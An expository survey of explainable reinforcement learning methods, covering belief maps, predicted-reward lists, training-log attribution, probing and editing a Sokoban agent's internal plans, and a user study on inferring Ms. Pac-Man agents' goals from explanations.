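Much of the mathematics is older than Yau and colleagues' work. Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, a table of expected future visits, in 1993. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) uses a version with an entry for each state and action, and with the same kind of update rule and the same multiplication by rewards as theirs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the successor representation in a maze. The expected number of visits to a neighbouring square is 5.97 under a policy that moves at random and keeps returning, and 1.0 under the best policy, which passes through once. Yau and colleagues' contribution was to use such a table to explain decisions to people.

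### What the maps showed in three games

In blackjack, the agent sees its own total and one of the dealer's cards. It can draw another card or stop, and it loses if its total passes 21. A belief map for one decision is a chart of the totals the agent expects to reach. The dealer's visible card never changes during a hand, so all the expected future states in a well-trained agent's maps have the same dealer's card.

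The most informative agent was one that Yau and colleagues mistrained on a small, biased set of past hands. Its map showed that it expected to reach 20 every time it drew on 15. With a full deck, drawing on 15 reaches 20 only with a five, about 8% of the time, and goes bust about 54% of the time. The agent's Q-values would show only that drawing looked better than stopping. The map also shows why it looked better, and a blackjack player could recognise that the reason is false.

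That error would make an agent reckless, but biased data could also make one too cautious. At a total of 12, only a ten or a picture card takes a player over 21, which happens in about 31% of draws. If an agent had only a few recorded draws at 12 and went bust on all of them, it would learn that drawing always loses, and its map would show every draw going bust. A user who knows the odds can therefore spot both kinds of bad advice from the map.

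The results for cart-pole were less clear. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. These are continuous, so an agent that uses a table has to divide them into ranges. Yau and colleagues compared such an agent with one that used a neural network, and the network's maps were fuzzier. A referee asked what anyone could infer from this beyond the agent doing something reasonable. The researchers suspected that a low learning rate, or poor examples among the stored past moves that the network learns from, had blurred the maps, but they tested neither cause. Since the maps are learned separately from the Q-values, they could also be less accurate than the Q-values.

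Cart-pole also shows how weak a check the second theorem provides. In the standard game, every step with the pole upright earns 1 point, so the Q-value equals the sum of the entries in the map. A map could place the cart at the wrong end of the track and still pass, as long as its entries added up to the right total.

In the taxi game, the agent drives around a grid of 25 squares, collects a passenger from one of four places and drops them at another. Yau and colleagues compared maps for different actions in the same state, usually the best and the second best. Subtracting one map from the other shows which states the agent expects to visit more often after one action than after the other. A detour appears as squares in only one of the maps.

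Subtracting one map from the other shows differences in timing as well as in route. Suppose the best action takes the taxi to the passenger in three moves, and the second-best action wastes a move and then follows the same route. The entry for the passenger's square is 0.9³ = 0.729 in one map and 0.9⁴ = 0.656 in the other, so the difference of 0.073 marks the square even though the routes are identical. The referee who asked why one of these pictures wasn't blank had run into this effect, and a user with less time than an expert reviewer could misread the picture too.

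Comparing actions in this way is useful when an agent gives advice, because people who receive a recommendation often have an alternative in mind. Like a Q-value, the second map assumes that the agent makes every choice after the first.

### Running the agent forward instead

An obvious alternative to a belief map is to let the agent keep playing and record what happens. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) had described such a method two years earlier. The method needs a model of how the environment responds to each action, which a programmer can train separately if none is available. The program uses this model to simulate the agent's policy and lists the states along the most probable path. Classifiers then translate each state into terms such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap".

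A user can also propose an alternative, for example by asking why the agent goes up and then right instead of right until it meets a wall. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the moves the user mentioned, strongest near the current state, and simulates the resulting policy. It then lists the consequences that differ between the two paths. In a pilot survey, 82 people looked at example explanations for a small grid with a monster and traps, and tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The survey did not ask them to find a fault.

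Referees asked Yau and colleagues why anyone should prefer a belief map to a simulation. They answered with the blackjack agent that had learned that a hand of 15 leads to 20. A simulation deals cards with the game's real odds, so it shows the agent going bust about as often as any player would and doesn't reveal what went wrong in training. The belief map records the mistaken expectation that led to the agent's decision.

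The reply is right, and it also limits what a belief map can offer a user. Someone who wants to know what will happen after a recommended action should trust the simulation in this case, because the map is wrong. The map is useful to a developer who wants to know why the agent chose as it did. Yau and colleagues named researchers and engineers as their audience, and they ran no study with users. The best check would be to compare the map with the simulation, since a difference would suggest that the training data were misleading. But in a hospital the only available simulator is often a model built from the same records as the policy, and it may repeat the same errors.

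Nobody has shown how common such gaps are. The conference's summary review of Yau and colleagues asked for evidence that the agent's forecasts differ from the real environment in practice, and one referee said the blackjack example proved only that a researcher can construct such a case. Another referee wanted a test like the one with the invisible paddle in Pong, in which the researcher uses the map to change the agent and checks whether its behaviour changes as expected. A simple test in blackjack would be to add representative hands to the agent's recorded ones. If the agent draws on 15 because its few recorded hands reached 20, it should then draw there less often. Yau and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

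### Neural networks and the size of the map

The second theorem covers only tables. Its induction depends on the fact that correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. Correcting a neural network for one state also shifts its outputs for other states. If separate networks estimate Q and H, their outputs can shift differently, so the visits multiplied by the rewards may no longer equal the Q-values. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold in this case. Because the map also has no influence on the agent's choices, it could drift away from the Q-values without any visible change in behaviour.

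The other obstacle is the size of a belief map. The standard taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries. For each entry, a full belief map needs a forecast over all 3,000, which makes nine million entries. Jueng's 100-entry grid would need 10,000. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* that no one has shown that belief maps scale to the complex environments where people most need explanations.

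### Counting concepts instead of states

Yau's doctoral thesis addresses the size problem by replacing the states with concepts that a person has chosen for the task. For cart-pole these might be "pole leaning left" or "cart near the edge". The belief-map rule otherwise stays the same, but it adds a short list with a 1 for every concept that currently holds, instead of a table with a single 1 for the exact state. With ten concepts, the taxi's nine million entries shrink to 30,000, and a reader sees "passenger on board" instead of a state number.

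This weakens the guarantee, because the expected visits to concepts add up to the Q-value only if the reward depends on nothing outside the list. Concepts make the map easier to read, but it can show a harm only if someone thought to list the relevant concept beforehand. For example, the forecast will omit a drug's damage to the kidneys if nobody listed kidney function.

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes a related design, in which one network is trained to predict the future totals of quantities that people have named, and a second to compute each Q-value from those predictions alone. Any prediction that changes the agent's preference must therefore appear in the explanation. In Lunar Lander, the quantities include the craft's speed, its tilt, its use of each engine and whether it lands safely.

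Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its parts add up exactly to the difference between the Q-values of two actions. Suppose action A's Q-value is 5 higher than action B's, with contributions of +5 for a safer landing, +3 for lower speed, +1 for tilt and −4 for fuel. These sum to 5, so the explanation is sound. To keep the explanation short, the method selects the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the safer landing is enough, since its +5 outweighs the −4 for fuel.

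A sound explanation accurately describes what the agent computed, but it can still contain a false forecast of a safe landing. The researchers prove that the predictions converge to nearly correct values in a version that uses tables, if the chosen features are expressive enough. Their neural version has only experimental support. It still removes one serious worry about belief maps for networks, because the forecast a person reads is the one that determined the agent's choice. Lin and colleagues criticize van der Waa and colleagues' simulations on similar grounds, because the simulations are not part of the agent's own calculation.

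Someone still has to choose the concepts. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) point out that relying on experts for this makes a method hard to apply in a new setting, because even a phrase like "close by" means different things in different environments. Their system tries to learn the meaning of such relations on its own.

Yau's thesis ends by suggesting another way to find the concepts, which is to detect symmetries automatically. A symmetry is a change to the state, with a matching change to the action, that leaves the problem the same. In cart-pole, pushing the cart left when the pole is falling left is the mirror image of pushing it right when the pole is falling right. A program that detects this symmetry can treat both as one situation, "pole falling, cart following", without an expert writing the concept down.

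Grouping states by symmetry is a sensible way to shrink a map, but it reflects how the task behaves, and people might group states by what worries them. Two states can fall into different groups even though a user sees no difference between them. The groups also have no names, so someone has to look at the members of each one and describe it. Many tasks where harm matters have few exact symmetries; for example, mirroring a road puts the car on the wrong side of it.

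### When the agent expects its reward

A belief map combines chance and delay into one number. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entry 0.729 could mean that a visit is certain to happen in three moves or that there is an 81% chance of a visit on the next move. Towers and colleagues separated predictions by time, but they predicted rewards instead of states.

Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95. The Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which are close and give no idea of how different the two trips are. Temporal reward decomposition has the network output a list of expected rewards, one for each coming time step:

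- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Each list adds up to the Q-value. The lists show that both routes earn 4 points in the end, and that the drone prefers down because the coins come sooner.

A network of this kind has *N* + 1 outputs for each action, one for the reward expected at each of the next *N* steps and one for everything after that. Training compares each output with the one before it in the next state's list of outputs, and the first output with the reward actually received. For example, the reward that the drone expects four steps from now should equal 0.95 times the reward that it expects three steps ahead once it has moved. When Towers and colleagues trained a network on only the sum of the list, it did not learn the right list. Many different lists have the same sum, which is the problem in Yau and colleagues' first theorem.

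Unlike belief maps, the method has worked on Atari games. The researchers retrained existing agents to output the lists in Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The retrained agents came close to the original scores but ran about 10% slower. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) plots the lists for agents that look 40 steps ahead. In Space Invaders, expected reward peaks every eight or nine steps, as the agent shoots at one alien after another. The peaks become lower and wider further into the future, because the timing of later hits is harder to predict.

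The difference between two actions' lists of expected rewards shows what choosing one action over the other changes. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between firing now and waiting peaks early and then dips, after which the two lists agree. Towers interprets this to mean that the agent would fire a moment later anyway, so the choice matters little in the long run. The lists can also make heat maps more specific by separating what matters for rewards at different times. In Breakout, the ball matters most for the reward expected on the next step, and the bricks matter more for the reward expected 40 steps ahead.

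A list of expected rewards cannot show a harm that the reward leaves out, however far ahead the list runs, whereas a belief map might show the agent heading for the harmful state. The peaks in the plots are also unlabelled. The Kangaroo agent that punched monkeys instead of rescuing its joey would have produced a row of peaks, and a viewer would have had to guess what earned the rewards. The method is also less informative for tasks where rewards are rare, since none may fall within the next 40 steps. Towers acknowledges that reading the plots takes some knowledge of reinforcement learning. He later added written summaries of the lists and tested them with users.

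The lists explain the retrained agent, whose Q-values are close to the original agent's but not identical. If someone keeps using the original agent, the lists explain a close copy of it rather than the agent itself.

### From a forecast back to the training log

A map can show that an agent expects a bad outcome without showing where that expectation came from. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) addresses this for a simulated car by tracing its decisions to particular events in training. The car drives in the CARLA simulator on a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every fifth of a second, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It learns an ordinary Q-table using seven features, including its speed and lane position.

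The researchers logged every update made in training and labelled those that involved a hazard, from touching the edge of the lane to a collision, as bad experiences. Because the table changes by a fixed formula, replaying the log reproduces it exactly. They also replayed the log once without the bad experiences, and once with those experiences but without their penalties. From 40 starting positions, the agent completed the full task 33 times with the original table and never with either altered table.

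The altered tables fail for different reasons. Skipping an action's bad experiences can leave its value at an optimistic initial estimate that no experience has corrected. Removing only the penalties lets the agent learn about the dangerous action without being discouraged from taking it, which sometimes hurt performance more. On a training stage with a pedestrian, the table without penalties reached the goal 10 times out of 40, compared with 32 for the table that skipped the bad experiences.

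To explain single decisions, Irfan and colleagues took 47 points shortly before an altered table failed and asked why the original table would have acted differently. At each point, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the original's choice if the experiences, or just their penalties, were removed. They found a group that made the original choose the failing action in 46 of the 47 cases, and a single experience was enough in 25.

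One explanation concerns a junction where the agent brakes and steers left instead of accelerating straight ahead. In training episode 435, going straight from that state had taken the car off the road. With that experience in the log, the agent prefers braking and steering left by 6.14. Without it, the agent prefers accelerating straight ahead by 1.49. If only the penalty is removed from the experience, the agent still prefers braking and steering left, by 0.48. Most of the shift toward braking and steering left therefore comes from the penalty, and the rest comes from the episode ending there.

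A developer can check an answer like this because it points to a dated event in a log rather than a coloured region of a screen. But the answers cover less of the agent's behaviour than the success rate suggests. The original agent had passed through the explained state in only 38 of 140 cases, because the researchers picked states on the failing tables' routes. They also removed ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the failing action at the same state, which changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed. When the original table took over from a failing one at the explained decision, it reached the goal in 3 of 9 runs. In the other six, the car was already too close to leaving the road.

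The evidence for the big effect on the full task is also limited, because skipping the bad experiences removed 75,614 of 344,627 updates and Irfan and colleagues did not try removing the same number of harmless ones. Many of the agent's choices were also near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best Q-values, so small edits could change them. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage only once, and exact replay works only for tables. For a neural network, they note, researchers would have to estimate the influence of each experience and check those estimates separately.

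The method also relies on a person's list of hazards to define which outcomes are bad. It can explain why the car avoids a move that once ended in a collision. But if the car recommends a dangerous move because the danger never came up in training, the log contains no bad experience that would reveal it.

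## Sokoban: reading a plan from inside the network

Yau and colleagues proved that Q-values cannot always reveal an agent's route, so they recorded the agent's expectations during training. Another option is to look inside the finished network, which holds far more information than it outputs. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Although its programmers had given it no planning procedure, the researchers could draw its intended routes on the board and change those routes by editing the network's internal activity.

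### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. This makes Sokoban a good test of planning, and such a push is a harmless version of an action that leaves an agent with no safe option.

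The agent sees an 8-by-8 board. It earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, earns 10 for finishing, and loses 0.01 for every move. It is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in component for simulating what a move would do or for searching through possible moves.

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network's design in 2019. It has three layers. Each has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers, called activations, for every square. The network updates all its activations three times before each move. Each update, or "tick", combines a square's activations with those of its neighbours and a summary of the whole board. The memory carries over to the next move. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

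Guez and colleagues found that such agents solve more levels when researchers make them stand still for the first few steps. Extra time should help an agent that plans, but a large collection of learned habits might produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore counted an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

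### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while keeping the network itself fixed. To test whether an image classifier represents stripes, for example, they collect its activations for striped and unstriped pictures and train the probe to tell the two groups apart.

Been Kim and colleagues built an explanation method on this idea in 2018. The concept activation vector for stripes is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary between the two groups, pointing to the striped side. The method calculates how much the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. It multiplies the slope of the zebra score with respect to each activation by the matching entry of the vector, then adds up the products. If the sum is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures,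 the concept's score for zebras is 0.8.

Bush and colleagues' probes choose among five answers instead of two. For each answer *k*, the probe has 32 learned weights, one for each activation at a square:

$$\text{score}_k = w_{k,1}\,g_1 + w_{k,2}\,g_2 + \dots + w_{k,32}\,g_{32}$$

Here *g* is the list of activations and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the list of weights for answer *k*. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a square had only two activations, 3 and −1. If the weights for "up" are 1 and 0, "up" scores 3. If the weights for "never" are 0 and 3, "never" scores −3, so the probe picks "up". A probe this simple can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

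### Which concepts the probes found

The researchers guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would keep track of two things for every square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't

Nobody can label these concepts from the board alone, because they depend on what the agent does later. Bush and colleagues ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, labelled every square afterwards, and tested the probes on 1,000 further episodes.

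Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged the F1 scores for the five answers, so the rare directions count as much as "never". As a baseline, they trained identical probes on the board itself. The table gives the average scores for the second layer, and a perfect score is 1.

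| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| One position in the network | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 positions in the network | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A single square of the board contains almost no information about what will happen there, but the matching position in the network contains a lot. Reading the surrounding positions as well adds little, so the network seems to store its forecast for each square at the matching position.

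The agent's plan is more like a map covered with arrows than a list of moves such as left, left, up. To test for a list, the researchers trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead from a whole layer. These probes did only slightly better than the baseline.

### How the plan changes with time to compute

When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board, they form connected paths that usually link each box to a target. Bush and colleagues watched these paths form over successive ticks. Several grew at once, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. In some levels the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and a few ticks later one of the boxes had a new destination. When they added a wall across a planned path partway through a level, the path moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut,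 the paths changed in some levels but not in others.

To measure the effect of computing time, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions of what the agent would eventually do became steadily more accurate.

Hand-made levels show why the extra time matters. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point but seals the corridor. When the corridor was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra steps to solve at least half the levels. Without them, the arrows in several of these levels showed the agent heading for the push that seals the corridor. During the extra steps, the agent stood still while a path grew backwards from the far end of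 the corridor. When the path reached the mouth, the plan changed to moving the near box out of the way.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that agents of this kind sometimes take extra time without being told to. They trained their own network to the same design, and it often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every circle loses points. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When they retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for doing nothing, it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

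A reading of the plan is least reliable at the start of a circle, where the box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not circling. In Sokoban, the early moves are often the ones that make a level unsolvable.

### Steering the agent

This evidence shows that the activations predict what the agent will do. To find out whether the agent uses them, Bush and colleagues changed them. In the example square, the activations are 3 and −1, and the probe predicts "up". Adding the weights for "never", 0 and 3, changes the activations to 3 and 2. "Up" still scores 3, but "never" now scores 6, so the probe predicts "never". The edit was designed to change the probe's prediction, so the experiment tests whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

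The researchers designed two types of levels, each with a short route and a long route to the same goal. In one type, the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, and in the other, it has to push a box to a target. They made 200 versions of each. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

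The agent took the long walking route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer the researchers edited, and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size, which succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels. Results varied widely between random vectors, and disrupting the network sometimes sent the agent the long way by accident. The trained vectors did much better on average, and the arrows after the edit showed the agent planning the longer route.

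Edits can also improve the agent's play. In 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time, adding an arrow into the corridor, or one that moved the near box aside, let it solve many of them. The effect depended on the layer. At the second, the corridor arrow worked well, but the box arrow did no better than a random vector.

### Why a working edit is stronger evidence than an accurate probe

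A probe can find information in a network's activations that the agent doesn't use, so an accurate probe shows only that the activations and the agent's future behaviour are related. If changing the activations changes the behaviour in the predicted way, the agent must be using them or something else the edit altered.

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues shows that the two kinds of evidence can differ widely. They edited activations in thousands of states from difficult standard levels and checked whether the agent's next action changed as intended. In their "best case", they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping a box.

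| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent next leaves a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but editing either rarely changed the agent's behaviour. Someone who relied on F1 scores would have trusted three readings that had little effect on what the agent did.

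However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the old plan and might have overridden the change. The layer where the plan can be read most accurately is also not always the best layer to edit. In a nine-layer version of the agent, Bush and colleagues could read box pushes slightly better at layer 8 but steered the agent far more successfully at layer 6.

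### Follow-up work: reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the 2024 network and found that they could read much of its plan without a probe. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a map with one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand. In 59, a high activation on a square meant that a box or the agent would move from there in a particular direction. The researchers could not find a meaning for 21 others.

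They tested these labels by wiping what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Editing the channels directly changed the agent's next move more often than editing through the probes did. The rates were 53.2% and 20.7% for the agent's own movement, and 86.3% and 82.5% for box movement. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had mixed the channels that matter with others that only correlate with them. The large gap for agent movement supports this, but the gap for box movement is within the margin of error.

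The weights connecting the channels also explain how the plan grows. Some copy a "push right" activation from one square to the next on the right, extending a path forwards, and others extend it backwards from a target. Walls contribute negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In 2024 the team could not find a value attached to each plan, so they reported, with low confidence, that the network did not compare competing plans. The later study found the competition in the weights, which fits Bush and colleagues' description of a search from both ends. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

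The analysis also showed that the agent's path activations do not weaken as a path gets longer, even though the agent loses points for every move. It usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects a box to a target sooner, and the agent tends to follow the first complete path. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser (a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning) whose goal differs slightly from the reward. The difference is harmless here, but a person who saw only the chosen route, drawn as arrows on a board, would not have discovered it.

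### What a user could do with the reading

If a program drew the arrows while the agent was computing its next move, a person could see a route before the agent took it. In the corridor levels, they could stop the agent, or give it five more steps and see whether the plan changed. The 2024 study suggests that these warnings could come early, because its box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

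A viewer can see the agent's planned route and still miss the danger. In the corridor levels, the fatal push puts a box on a target, which looks like progress, but it also blocks the only way to the other box. None of the three studies had users decide from the arrows whether to intervene.

Like a simulation, a probe also fails to show what the agent expected when that expectation was mistaken, because researchers train the probe on what actually happened after each state. A probe trained on Yau and colleagues' mistrained blackjack agent would learn to label the activations behind the false forecast as "bust", and the user would not learn that the agent had expected to reach 20.

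Researchers also have to guess which concepts to probe for. This is easy in Sokoban because playing the game means choosing routes on a grid, and the network's memory has the same layout as the grid. When Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food, pills and ghosts, their probe for the agent's next approach to a square found little. After some experimenting, they got better results with a version limited to the next 16 steps. They suspect that even this concept only correlates with the real plan, because the agent seemed to head for a particular pill or ghost instead of planning a fixed number of steps ahead. A failed probe can therefore mean that the agent has no plan or that the researchers tested for the wrong concept.

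Sokoban is also small and predictable, since the whole board is visible and the same push always has the same result. The network in the 2024 study is small too, with only 1.29 million parameters. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in an agent with a more ordinary image-processing network and no memory, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They suggest applying the method to Breakout by probing for the bricks an agent will remove over the next ten hits, then editing the activations to make it dig somewhere else. This would be a much more direct test than a heat map of whether an agent aims to dig a tunnel, but they did not carry it out.

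### Concepts that nobody chose

If guessing concepts is the obstacle, a network might learn its own concepts. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried this with teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only what is nearby. The network converts the agent's observations into 16 "concept slots" and calculates its Q-values from these slots, weighted by a summary of the whole team's slots. Unlike the concepts in SCoBots, the slots have no names at first. Training encourages them to keep enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw.

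The researchers name the slots afterwards. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as an enemy's state or the soldier's own, and then match each part to a different slot. On a map where three soldiers fight five enemies, they gave 11 slots labels such as "enemy unit 1 tracking" and "self-state". This procedure always assigns a label to a slot for every part of the observation, even if the slot mixes several things together. Each slot also holds 16 numbers, so it can carry much more information than its label describes.

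To test the slots, Sun and colleagues fixed one at a time as either absent or present and played ten games per setting. The unmodified team won every game. It won none when the slot for enemy 3 or the slot for the soldier's own state was fixed as absent, but still won nine when either of the two teammate slots was. Fixing the slot for enemy 1 as present also reduced the team's wins to two.

The team clearly depends on some of these slots, but the results do not show that the labels are right, because removing a slot can hurt the team without showing what the slot represents. Bush and colleagues predicted a specific change, that the agent would take the long route, and then observed it. The equivalent test in StarCraft would be to switch off the slot for enemy 3 and check whether the soldiers ignored that enemy while fighting the others normally. Sun and colleagues followed the slot for enemy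 1 through one episode, and its activity fell when the enemy was far away and dropped sharply when the enemy died. This supports the label, but the evidence comes from one agent in one game.

The labels also describe the present, such as where an enemy is or how healthy the soldier is. They could help a person see what a decision depends on, but not what the team is trying to achieve.

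## Ms. Pac-Man: can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

The researchers who read a Sokoban agent's route from its network had built the probes themselves and knew what the arrows meant. A doctor or a driver would have to judge an agent from a finished explanation. Few researchers have studied explanations of goals. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) and counted 192 papers that explain a whole policy and 105 that explain single actions, but only 3 that explain what an agent is trying to achieve.

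In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man for different rewards, then asked 100 people recruited online to identify an agent's goal from explanations.

### Four goals and four explanations

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The four agents had these rewards:

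- **Eat dots:** 1 point for every dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for every pill and every blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step alive.

An agent that maximises the last reward tries to die as quickly as it can. The researchers included it to see whether people would notice a goal that no sensible player has. Of the agents in the experiment, it comes closest to having a harmful policy.

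For each question, participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision at one moment in the game and chose among the four goals. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation:

- **Similar training clips:** a video of what the agent did in training from a similar position.
- **Predicted rewards:** a chart and a written summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence describing the agent's next move.
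- **Heat map:** the parts of the screen that most influence the next move.

With 20 game positions and four agents, there were 80 questions for each kind of explanation. Five people answered each question, and every participant answered four questions per kind. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with 3 or 4 of 4 right | Confident answers, out of 400 | Confident answers that were right | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
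|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clips | 53.0% | 44 | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 5 | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

People clearly beat guessing on every goal only with the clips. If 100 people guessed at random, about 5 would get at least three of their four answers right, and about 5 in 100 did so with heat maps.

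The clips are also the least like an explanation, since the viewer just watches the agent act. Clips from training, like a belief map, would not have revealed that the agent in CoinRun had learned the wrong goal.

### Recognising the agent trained to lose

Even with the clips, most people did not recognise the self-destructive agent. In roughly 100 answers about it, people identified its goal correctly 45 times, thought it was after pills and ghosts 28 times, and thought it was trying to survive 21 times. An agent trying to die and an agent hunting blue ghosts both run towards ghosts, which may explain some of the confusion. Clips worked best for the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%).

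Participants who saw predicted rewards identified the self-destructive agent slightly more often, in 50.5% of answers, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign of the predicted rewards, which was negative for the self-destructive agent and positive for the other three. A participant could therefore identify that agent without understanding anything else on the chart.

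Someone who noticed only the sign would recognise that agent every time and have a one-in-three chance on each of the others, averaging 50% overall. The participants averaged 34.9%, so many missed even this clue. The clue also depends on how the programmer wrote the reward. An agent that earned a point for every life it lost would have nearly the same goal, but its chart would show positive rewards.

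When participants read only the agent's next action, they did well on the agent trained to survive (46.5% correct) and about as well as guessing on the rest. Part of this success came from a bias toward answering "survive". They chose it 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was correct equally often. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly, but they say this needs more research. If they are right, users would be slow to suspect a harmful goal when the evidence is ambiguous.

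When participants saw heat maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four agents. They most often mistook the self-destructive agent for the one that ate dots (37 answers). People can infer a goal from a heat map only if the network relies on the parts of the screen that they associate with that goal, and here it apparently did not.

### Confident answers and wrong answers

Confidence helped indicate whether an answer was right only for the clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones. For the next-action sentences, very confident answers were right 20.8% of the time, worse than guessing. More than half of the answers in that condition were confident or very confident.

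Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the clips, although they were 24 points less accurate with the sentences. They gave the predicted rewards the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, but did better with them than with heat maps or next-action sentences. A designer who ranked these methods by asking users what helped them would therefore get the order wrong. Users who wrongly think they understand the agent also have less reason to check its advice.

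A statistical model based on age, gender, education, and previous knowledge of AI and the game explained only 22% of the variation in people's accuracy. People who took longer tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was weak.

Towers and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their survey. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and clearer descriptions might have raised the scores. With only four questions per explanation, one mistake changes a participant's score a lot. The survey tested comprehension but had no attention checks to catch people who rushed. The agents were trained for a fairly short 10 million steps and sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which could mislead even a careful viewer.

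The study had no group without explanations. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends such a group and suggests that a plain description of the next action can sometimes take its place. If the next-action sentences are the baseline, predicted rewards added about six percentage points and heat maps added nothing.

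### From predicting a move to judging a goal

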